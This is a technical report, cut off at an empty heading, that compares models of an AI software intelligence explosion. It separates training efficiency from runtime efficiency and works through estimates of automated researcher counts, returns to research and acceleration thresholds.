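# Training efficiency and runtime efficiency as separate channels in models of AI takeoff

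## What the two kinds of efficiency are, and how each adds research labour

AI systems improve partly because developers buy more and better chips, and partly because researchers improve the software through better training methods, cleaner data and more efficient code. Models of AI takeoff, the hypothetical period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it, are used to study how the pace of progress changes once AI systems do the software research. Many of these models represent the state of software with a single number, but better software can save computation in two places. Training efficiency concerns the computation used to train an AI model, and runtime efficiency (which many papers call inference efficiency) concerns the computation used to run it. To a first approximation, gains in training efficiency make automated researchers more capable, while gains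 in runtime efficiency let developers run more of them.

Compute means computation and the chips that supply it. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in the equivalent number of standard chips, usually Nvidia H100s. A developer uses training compute once per model, over weeks or months, to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to fit the training data. Running compute, or inference compute, is needed for as long as the finished model is in use, because every token it generates (a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than a word) requires more arithmetic. Developers also use compute for experiments, the trial runs in which researchers find out whether an idea works. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents,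 with about 44 per cent running models and the rest used for training and experiments.

Capability ordinarily means what a finished model can do and how well. It rises when a developer uses more training compute, and also when researchers find ways to get more out of the same compute, which is usually called algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data among the easy algorithmic gains.

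When AI systems do that work, they find better software, which the developer installs on the chips it already owns. The same chips then deliver more research, which leads to better software again. This loop needs no new chips, which matters for speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements usually wait on years of manufacturing and construction, while a developer can put an improved AI system back to work in research almost immediately. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave the self-sustaining version of the loop its current name, the software intelligence explosion.

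People sometimes mean different things by this loop. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes two short accounts from 2025. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe AI researchers who improve their own algorithms, so that a fixed stock of compute can run even more AI researchers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe AIs smart enough to find algorithms for smarter AIs, which find algorithms for still smarter ones. As quoted, the first account is only about the number of AI researchers, while the second is only about how smart the AIs are.

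### Two places to save computation

Training efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips and 100 days to train. After a twofold gain in training efficiency, the same chips can produce an equally good model in 50 days. If they run for the full 100 days, they produce the model that 20,000 chips would have produced with the old methods. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so the developer still owns 10,000 chips but now has 20,000 chips' worth of effective training compute.

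Runtime efficiency is how little compute a model needs to run at a given level of performance. If 1,000 chips can run 5,000 copies of a model, doubling runtime efficiency lets them run 10,000 copies, each as capable as before. This doubles effective running compute but may leave effective training compute unchanged. The developer could instead run 5,000 copies faster, but the counts of copies below ignore that option.

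Some techniques specifically improve runtime efficiency. Eth and Davidson name quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Many other improvements raise both training and runtime efficiency, so the two are easily mistaken for one quantity. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, whose results appear in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and changing profit margins, so not all of the fall comes from runtime efficiency.

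### Counting automated researchers

An automated researcher is one running copy of a model doing AI research work. How many of them a developer can have at once is a matter of division:

$$\text{number of researchers} = \frac{\text{running compute} \times \text{runtime efficiency}}{\text{compute per researcher}}$$

Runtime efficiency here is an index that starts at 1, and compute per researcher is the amount needed to do one researcher's work with the software available at the starting date. Training efficiency is not part of this calculation, so it can change the count only if the developer uses it to train a model that needs less compute to run.

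Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which provided about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from usage. Roughly 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for outside programs that call the model, comes to 20 trillion. The median of the combined estimate was 19 trillion.

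It is hard to decide how many tokens equal a day's human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate 19 trillion tokens is the output of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not be equivalent to a token of human thought. On software tasks that the testing organisation METR had timed with human professionals, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour a person took. At that rate, a working day equals 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens is the output of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

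In the terms of the formula, 7 million workers sharing 19 trillion tokens get about 2.7 million tokens a day each, which costs roughly $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP:

$$\frac{10^{25} \times 1}{1.4 \times 10^{18}} \approx 7 \text{ million}$$

Double the runtime efficiency and the same chips carry 14 million.

Other published counts are in the same region, with one exception. Chan and colleagues use Epoch AI's method with a different divisor, 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the average output of models in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. With $10^{13}$ tokens a day they get 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, and in their main text they claim only "at least millions". Eth and Davidson start from the training run instead. Training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a frontier model can afterwards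 run a great many copies: probably hundreds of thousands when they wrote in early 2025, each producing about ten words a second, and many millions within a few years. The exception is an older method that divides compute by a guess at the brain's processing rate, $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Epoch AI reports that it gives about 100,000 workers for OpenAI, some 70 times fewer than its own median. (Epoch AI's text gives the gap as 500-fold, which does not fit its own figures.)

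All of these counts are large compared with the thousands of researchers whom frontier companies now employ, but they are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's 7 million workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, and a large part of AI research may not be among them. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Eth and Davidson consider a much less favourable case, in which the first systems able to do the whole job think for thousands of seconds to match one second of useful human work. A thousandfold penalty would cut 7 million to 7,000, which is about the size of the current human workforce. Every count of this type also assumes that the developer uses all its capacity for running models on research, including the part that now serves paying customers.

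### What extra researchers buy

A thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times faster, for two separate reasons.

One is diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, and each can be found only once, so further gains take more work. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has required more and more research labour. Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect on the loop with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double runtime efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. The loop speeds up if the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in six weeks, but slows down if it takes six, which they finish in three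 months. Whether the loop speeds up therefore depends on whether the research force grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the next gain, and formal models express this condition as a threshold.

The other reason is the parallel-work penalty, which economists call "stepping on toes". Ten people working for one month usually achieve less than one person working for ten months, because they duplicate work and because some steps cannot begin until others finish. Growth models represent the penalty as an exponent, λ, which is at most 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

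Runtime efficiency adds researchers working in parallel, which is what this penalty applies to. The value of a better researcher is much harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues remark that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case a head count would understate the importance of quality. They also concede that, while a gain in runtime efficiency translates directly into a larger workforce, it is unclear how to convert a gain in training efficiency into a number of researchers.

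### Three distinctions that run together

Whether an efficiency gain raises the quality of AI systems or the number running depends on how the developer uses the savings. A training gain therefore need not go towards quality, nor a runtime gain towards numbers. Eth and Davidson give two examples from OpenAI, which used training gains mostly to get similar performance at lower cost and higher speed when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used them to get a more capable model when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They also warn that the same training gain cannot be counted in full towards both quality and numbers.

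The trade also works in the other direction. When a model needs less compute to run, its developer can keep the same number of copies and improve their answers by letting each one reason for longer. Each trade has limits. Doubling training efficiency does not generally halve the compute needed to run a model, and Epoch AI notes that humans can do some tasks that current AI systems cannot, however much compute those systems use at runtime.

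Tadepalli defines capability and efficiency differently. In Tadepalli's model, "capability" is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, so a clearer name would be automated task share. "Efficiency" is research output per unit of running compute on the tasks that AI already does. If a model starts writing better code with the same compute, most people would say that it has become more capable, and Eth and Davidson classify it that way, but Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency. This assumes that quality and compute are interchangeable within a single task, so that doing the task outstandingly well is equivalent to doing it adequately with less compute. Tadepalli admits that this is the same swap of quality for quantity that the model was meant to avoid, but argues that it is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. That argument seems fair for debugging,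 but less so for choosing what to work on.

A few invented cases show how the three distinctions cut across one another.

| Software gain | Compute it saves | Effect on the research force | Tadepalli's pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation lets the same chips run twice as many copies | Running | More researchers | Output per unit of compute |
| Cleaner data lets the developer train a smaller model that is just as good | Training | More researchers | Output per unit of compute |
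| Cleaner data yields a model that writes better code | Training | Better researchers | Output per unit of compute |
| Cleaner data yields a model that can design experiments only humans could design before | Training | Better researchers | Automated task share |
| Cheaper running lets each copy reason for longer and make fewer mistakes on tasks it already does | Running | Better researchers | Output per unit of compute |

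Efficiency as Tadepalli uses the term is therefore broader than runtime efficiency, since it includes quality gains that began as savings in training. Training and runtime efficiency are also hard to separate in measurement. The obvious way to track runtime efficiency is to measure how much runtime compute a model needs to reach a fixed test score. That figure falls when engineers quantise a model, but it also falls when a developer uses a training gain to build a smaller one.

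## Theory: models with a single measure of software

The simplest approach is to combine training efficiency and runtime efficiency in a single measure of software. Many takeoff models do this, and modellers use them to study how fast software improves once AI systems do the research. The models' growth equation comes from economics, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress when ideas get harder to find.

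### When the doubling time shrinks

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses the equation in this form:

$$\dot{S} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is the level of software, $\dot{S}$ is how fast it rises, $R$ is the amount of research going on at that moment, and $a$ is a constant. The exponent λ is the parallel-work penalty, and β expresses how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $S$ gives the proportional growth rate and makes the role of β easier to see:

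$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

If the amount of research stays the same, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. So far companies have made up for this by hiring more researchers. After full automation, better software enlarges the research force instead, and Forethought makes research labour proportional to software. Putting $S$ in place of $R$, and folding the constants into a new one, $k$, gives

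$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = k\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, because the research force is larger, and divides it by $2^{\beta}$, because the remaining problems are harder. Doubling times move inversely to the growth rate, so

$$\frac{\text{next doubling time}}{\text{last doubling time}} = 2^{\beta-\lambda} = 2^{\lambda\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad \text{where } r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

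The doubling time shrinks only if λ is larger than β, which is to say only if r is above 1.

This r, the returns to research effort, is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose human research and software both grow at steady rates. Each doubling of research multiplies the growth rate of software by $2^{\lambda}$, and λ/β doublings of software bring the rate back to where it was, so software must double λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. Modellers can therefore estimate r from the record of human research, before any AI system has automated the work.

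Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes 30 days, and ignore the parallel-work penalty for now (λ = 1). If r is 0.7, each doubling of software requires 1/0.7 = 1.43 doublings of cumulative research, so it takes $2^{1.43}$ = 2.69 times as much research as the doubling before. The research force has only doubled, so the second doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the first, or about 40 days. If r is 1.4, the second doubling requires 1.64 times as much research as the first, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.82 of the time, or about 25 days.

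| Length of three successive doublings, in days | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parallel-work penalty (λ = 1) | 30, 40, 54 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 25, 20 |
| Forethought's central guess (exponent of 0.3) | 30, 33, 36 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 28, 27 |

The exponent in the lower row is 0.3 because Forethought sets the parallel-work penalty at 0.6, then halves it to reflect that labour is only one of two inputs to research. The other input, compute for experiments, stays fixed in this scenario. The 0.3 replaces λ throughout, including in the definition of r. The threshold stays at 1, but the pace of progress changes more gradually. At r = 1.4, software has to double about 12 times before the pace of progress doubles, compared with three or four times in the upper row.

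Progress with r below 1 could still be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, and calculate a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined, but it would come when AI systems could already do all of AI research.

The value of r cannot stay above 1 indefinitely, because there must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. Forethought lowers r by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.4, progress would speed up over the first two-sevenths of the doublings and slow down over the rest. With this rule and wide ranges for the inputs, the simulations give a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than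 one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. The rule is mainly a convenience, and Forethought acknowledges that it could be very wrong in either direction.

### Shapes of growth on either side of the threshold

Without a ceiling, and with r at 1.4 and no parallel-work penalty, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 167 days. Software would then be infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it is slower than any exponential. With r at 0.7 and no penalty, for example, software eventually grows roughly as the 2.3rd power of time.

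Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that the jump from exponential growth straight to a singularity is largely a product of the chosen equation. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions cross 1 at the same place, where λ equals β.) If the growth of software depends on a power of $S$, everything faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Other functions leave room in between. Suppose each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The number of researchers, $A$, then grows according to

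$$\dot{A} = k\,A\log A$$

and follows an exponential of an exponential. It outruns every ordinary exponential and yet is finite on every date.

Ord admits that this result would be only a curiosity on its own, because a slight parallel-work penalty could push growth out of the narrow zone. The more important objection is that the equation treats the loop as continuous, whereas a real developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before the gain can feed back. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it were always a month, only five trips would fit into the 167 days above, and five finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

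A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a year add up to two years. If they instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite and there is no singularity. The doubling times in the table aren't enough to tell whether a singularity occurs, because the doubling time can fall to zero while the generation time stays constant, if each generation brings more doublings than the last.

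Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps) may take seconds to test, but better pretraining, the main phase of training, takes months. In the trajectory Ord finds plausible, growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens generation times, returns to exponential at a much higher rate once they can get no shorter, and levels off near some limit of the technology.

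This keeps r = 1 as the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down in the simple equation, but weakens what anyone can conclude from measuring r. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between software and its growth rate, and researchers can observe only part of it. Ord counts a measured value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times.

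Ord points out that much of this work measures computational efficiency, so it describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence. But even unlimited effective compute for both training and running AI might not produce a system that excels at everything. Current training methods work best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off on other tasks.

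### What counts as a doubling of software

A modeller who uses a single number for software has to decide how training and runtime efficiency gains each affect it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates the years between AI that could readily automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In its model, software multiplies physical compute, so doubling software has exactly the same effect as doubling the number of arithmetic operations available.

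Davidson applies this multiplier in two places. It raises the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. It also raises the number of AI systems that a given stock of chips can run. His central guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to match human professionals at every cognitive task would require $10^{36}$ FLOP to train and $10^{16}$ FLOP per second to run. Software ten times as good lowers both requirements tenfold.

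In a post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson defined software as the quality of algorithms for training AI. A measure of training efficiency therefore also serves as the measure of runtime efficiency. This is reasonable for code that speeds up the arithmetic used in both training and running models. It works poorly for distillation, which reduces the compute needed to run a model but not the compute needed to train the original large model.

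In the 2023 model, a software gain always improves both training and running, but developers can also substitute running compute for training compute, up to a cap. They can make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained model longer to think. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. On his central guesses, the world's chips could run about 10 trillion human-level systems by the time anyone had trained one. He estimates that developers could use this surplus to get by with a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller, possibly even smaller, and allowing for this brings his best-guess dates forward by about five years.

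In Eth and Davidson's paper-writing example, software doubles only when runtime efficiency doubles. Outside the example, they also count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the cognitive output of AI systems as much as doubling efficiency would. They call this a choice of units and acknowledge that the unit is less clear before AI can do all of the research.

Forethought applies the same rule in terms of copies. Software doubles when a developer can run twice as many parallel copies on the same compute, and any other gain counts as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress by as much as doubling the copies would. Research labour is then proportional to software by definition, because software is measured in units of research labour. This makes $S$ hard to measure, since no existing record of AI progress uses that unit.

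Gains in thinking speed are the easiest to convert into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. On Forethought's central values, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast, because the penalty for working in parallel doesn't apply to extra speed. Doubling thinking speed therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of copies 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times.

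Quality is much harder to convert. The best historical data concern training efficiency, so a modeller needs the quality-quantity exchange rate, θ, which is how many doublings of the number of researchers are worth as much as one doubling of effective training compute. Forethought settles on about 2. The value of θ can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, so the same history could fit either the left or the right column of the table above. For example, if training efficiency has doubled 0.7 times for each doubling of research effort, and developers put the whole gain into better models, then a θ of 1 gives an r of 0.7 and progress slows down, while a θ of 2 gives an r of 1.4 and progress speeds up.

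### Why modellers keep them together

One reason to use a single measure, even though so much depends on this conversion, is that the models already have more unknowns than anyone can determine precisely. Forethought's basic simulation needs only four inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, r, the distance to the ceiling, and the exponent on labour. Its range for the initial speed-up alone is 2 to 32. Splitting software in two would add separate returns for each half, and an explicit exchange rate between them, to what Forethought calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

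The available data also suit a model with one output better. A researcher can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, without knowing λ and β separately. To estimate separate returns for training and runtime efficiency, the researcher would also want to know how much effort went into each, which a count of people publishing in the field doesn't show. Much of the work would also count toward both.

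Eth and Davidson add that the two efficiencies have probably grown at similar rates. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and runtime efficiency every 15. If the two also respond similarly to research effort, r above 1 for one implies r above 1 for the other. But this argument relies on the two being roughly similar, and the evidence comes from image recognition, which is quite different from automated AI research. Eth and Davidson say that r above 1 for training efficiency is not straightforwardly a condition for a software intelligence explosion. They treat it as a rough indicator and call for more research on how the two efficiencies are related.

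Forethought also lists this shortcut as a limitation. It says that it does not separate "capability gains from inference gains" and that, as far as it can tell, this does not bias the results in a particular direction. That is plausible as long as the mix of the two kinds of gain stays much the same as in the past and θ stays roughly constant. Neither condition is guaranteed once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. If most of the remaining gains were in runtime efficiency, an estimate of r that came largely from converted training gains would be too high. As a partial check, Forethought also estimates r from runtime efficiency alone, which removes the need to assign a value to quality and necessarily gives a lower figure.

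## Theory: models that count the quality and the number of researchers separately

A two-stock model tracks the quality and the number of researchers separately. It treats training efficiency and runtime efficiency as two stocks, which is what economists call levels that build up over time, instead of using one stock for all software. Its main result is that gains in training and runtime efficiency can sustain an acceleration together even when neither could alone.

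### The additive condition

The derivation below is original to this report and starts from the growth equation in the previous section. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed, and it leaves out constants that affect only the speed.

Let $K$ be cumulative research effort, the running total of $R^{\lambda}$. As before, $R$ is the amount of research going on at each moment and λ is the parallel-work penalty, so

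$$\dot{K} = R^{\lambda}$$

Training efficiency, $T$, and runtime efficiency, $E$, both rise with $K$, but each has its own β for how quickly further gains get harder to find:

$$T = K^{1/\beta_T}, \qquad E = K^{1/\beta_E}$$

With the chips fixed, the number of researchers is proportional to $E$. The exchange rate θ converts quality into numbers, since one doubling of $T$ is worth θ doublings of the number of researchers. Research input is therefore

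$$R = E\,T^{\theta}$$

Substituting the expressions for $T$ and $E$, and dividing by $K$ to get a growth rate, gives

$$\frac{\dot{K}}{K} = K^{\,r_E + \theta r_T - 1}, \qquad \text{where } r_E = \frac{\lambda}{\beta_E} \text{ and } r_T = \frac{\lambda}{\beta_T}$$

The growth rate rises as research accumulates only if the exponent is positive:

$$r_E + \theta\, r_T > 1$$

$T$ and $E$ are fixed powers of $K$, so they speed up and slow down along with it.

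Suppose $r_E$ is 0.6, $r_T$ is 0.4, θ is 2, and there is no parallel-work penalty (λ = 1). Doubling $K$ then raises runtime efficiency by 52 per cent, so the same chips can run 1.52 times as many researchers. It also raises training efficiency by 32 per cent, which makes each researcher as useful as 1.74 of the old ones. Each doubling of $K$ takes twice as much research as the one before, so the research force must become at least twice as productive to keep the next doubling from taking longer. Neither gain is enough by itself, but multiplied together they make the research force 2.64 times as productive.

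| Efficiency that improves | Left side of the condition | Growth in research input per doubling of $K$ | Length of three successive doublings of $K$, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime only | 0.6 | 1.52x | 30, 40, 52 |
| Training only | 0.8 | 1.74x | 30, 34, 40 |
| Both | 1.4 | 2.64x | 30, 23, 17 |

The two kinds of gain reinforce each other because extra copies and better researchers can each work on both training methods and runtime efficiency.

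### When a single measure is exact

If $S$ stands for the product $E\,T^{\theta}$, then research input is simply $S$, and $S$ is itself a power of $K$. This is the single-measure model again, with

$$r = r_E + \theta\, r_T$$

The example is therefore the r = 1.4 case from the previous section. $S$ is also Forethought's unit of software, which measures every gain by the equivalent number of parallel copies. Under the assumptions above, merging the two efficiencies gives exactly the right pace of progress.

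$S$ doesn't distinguish the number of researchers from their quality. With θ at 2, a thousandfold rise in $S$ could mean a thousand times as many copies of the same model, or the same number of copies of a model trained with 32 times the effective compute. Forethought reports Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, which think four times as fast and are also significantly more capable.

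The formula can also be used to check how a modeller estimates r. Forethought starts from returns of 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision and doubles this to 2.8, because it takes θ to be about 2. It then makes several adjustments, but none adds a separate term for gains that reduce only the compute needed to run a model, such as quantisation. In this respect, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. However, adding an $r_E$ estimated from falling prices would overcorrect, because $E$ should include only the savings that $T$ does not already account for.

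The equivalence holds only if θ is constant. In the example, the loop accelerates only if θ is above 1. If θ fell from 2 to 0.8 as models improved, the sum would fall to 0.92 and progress would start to slow, even though research still produced efficiency gains as readily as before. A single-measure model could reproduce this only by lowering r, without identifying the cause. Forethought bases its θ of about 2 on toy machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and the value may differ for more capable systems. The formula also assumes that quality and numbers can replace each other without limit. If neither could replace the other, the slower channel would limit the pace of progress.

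Gains must also take effect at once. A developer can install faster code on chips that are already running a model, but a better training method improves quality only after the developer has trained another model with it. Ord's objection to models with no delay in the loop therefore applies more strongly to the training term.

### How the division of effort matters

So far both efficiencies have drawn on the same total of research. A developer would more likely assign some researchers to training and others to running costs. If a constant share $s$ of research goes to training efficiency and the rest to runtime efficiency, research input becomes

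$$R = s^{\theta r_T}\,(1-s)^{r_E}\;K^{1/\beta_E + \theta/\beta_T}$$

The share appears only in the multiplier in front of $K$, so it changes how fast everything happens but leaves the exponent on $K$ and the threshold unchanged.

The share of effort that goes to training can still have a large effect on speed. Progress is fastest when that share equals $\theta r_T/(r_E + \theta r_T)$, which is 57 per cent in the example. At the same level of $K$, a developer progresses at 60 per cent of the maximum speed if the share is 90 per cent, and at 16 per cent if it is 99 per cent. The developer is above the threshold at all three shares. At 100 per cent, runtime efficiency stops improving, so the condition loses its first term and the sum drops from 1.4 to 0.8.

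The sharp break between 99 and 100 per cent appears only if the division has been in place for a long time. If a developer had always split its research equally and then cut runtime work to 1 per cent, its total research would have to grow about 50-fold before its cumulative work on runtime efficiency doubled. In the meantime, it would depend almost entirely on training gains. The threshold describes the eventual result of a steady policy, which may come too late to matter.

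### Separate growth rates for training and running

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how fast the world's total AI research effort is growing. It gives separate growth rates for training and for running AI models, and each rate includes additional chips as well as better software.

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 4.5x |
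| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3x |
| Effective training compute (the two above combined) | over 10x |
| Runtime efficiency | about 10x |
| Physical compute for running models | 2.5x |
| Number of AI researchers, at fixed quality | about 25x |
| The same, including improvements made after the main training phase | about 75x |

The figure for runtime efficiency comes from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens at the end of 2022, and by early 2025 a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. The extra factor of 3 in the last row is Anthropic's informal estimate of the effect of improvements such as better prompting and tool use.

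The 25x is the product of 10x for runtime efficiency and 2.5x for running compute. The growth in effective training compute isn't a separate factor, because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use all of it to reduce the compute needed to run models. They also assume that extra running compute goes entirely into more copies rather than longer thinking, and that the share of copies doing research stays the same. In the model, therefore, only the number of AI researchers changes, while their quality is assumed to stay fixed. Research effort then rises in proportion to the number of copies, although they acknowledge that this is debatable.

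They think the head count understates growth, because developers could choose to run fewer but smarter systems. As an example of what quality can do, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. So a crowd may fail to match one exceptional person at a task that needs a single coherent plan. Much of AI research probably divides up more easily than a chess game.

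It is less certain how much training gains reduce the cost of running models. In the main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of capability. In a footnote, they calculate from the scaling of language models that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. By that rule, a tenfold increase in effective training compute would make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the AI population would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. The price data support the higher figure, but prices have fallen partly because chips have become cheaper.

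These rates are also weak evidence by themselves about a software intelligence explosion, because much of the growth comes from hardware. With the chips fixed, the 4.5x and the 2.5x both disappear, and the table leaves software gains of 3x from training algorithms and 3x from later improvements, or 9x a year even on the more generous conversion. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on earlier estimates of the returns to research to judge whether the software loop would accelerate, and put the chance at roughly even. Their forecasts for the coming decade multiply training compute, algorithmic efficiency and running compute, with no separate rate for runtime efficiency. In these forecasts, an accelerating loop raises the average growth of algorithmic efficiency from 2x to 8x a year, and the growth of AI research effort from at least 12x to at least 50x.

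### Measuring the strength of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead separates how capable a model is from how efficiently researchers can train it. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, is the paper's term for training efficiency. Capability, $C$, depends on $A$ and on the amount of training compute. Human researchers and capable AI systems together improve $A$.

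The strength of each link in this chain is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past progress on the pace of new progress, and it is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. The second follows the loop from efficiency to capability and back to new efficiency gains. For comparison with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers, all of which they want AI companies to help measure:

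$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. To estimate it, outsiders would need the training compute of recent models and a breakdown of research budgets into spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems for research. No public data exist on spending to run AI systems for research.

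The middle number, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and it is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of what researchers gain from a more capable model. They also want to know how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. An inexpensive way to find out would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

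The third number, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. It is the best measured of the three, if better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute.

#### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. The third number, estimated from the relationship between training compute and the index, is 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself only if the middle number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

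The best available estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, and spreading that gain over the 16 points gives the 9 per cent. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating in a self-sustaining way, although the effect of each point has probably been increasing. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a lower figure would put the loop even further below the threshold.

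Other inputs could change the answer. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5x to 10x a year, depending partly on the scale of the training runs and on whether they include work done after the main training phase. At 10x, if nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the requirement would fall to around 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. At 2.5x, an estimate for the main training phase of frontier models, the requirement would rise to about 18 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would also raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

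#### The exchange rate inside the calibration

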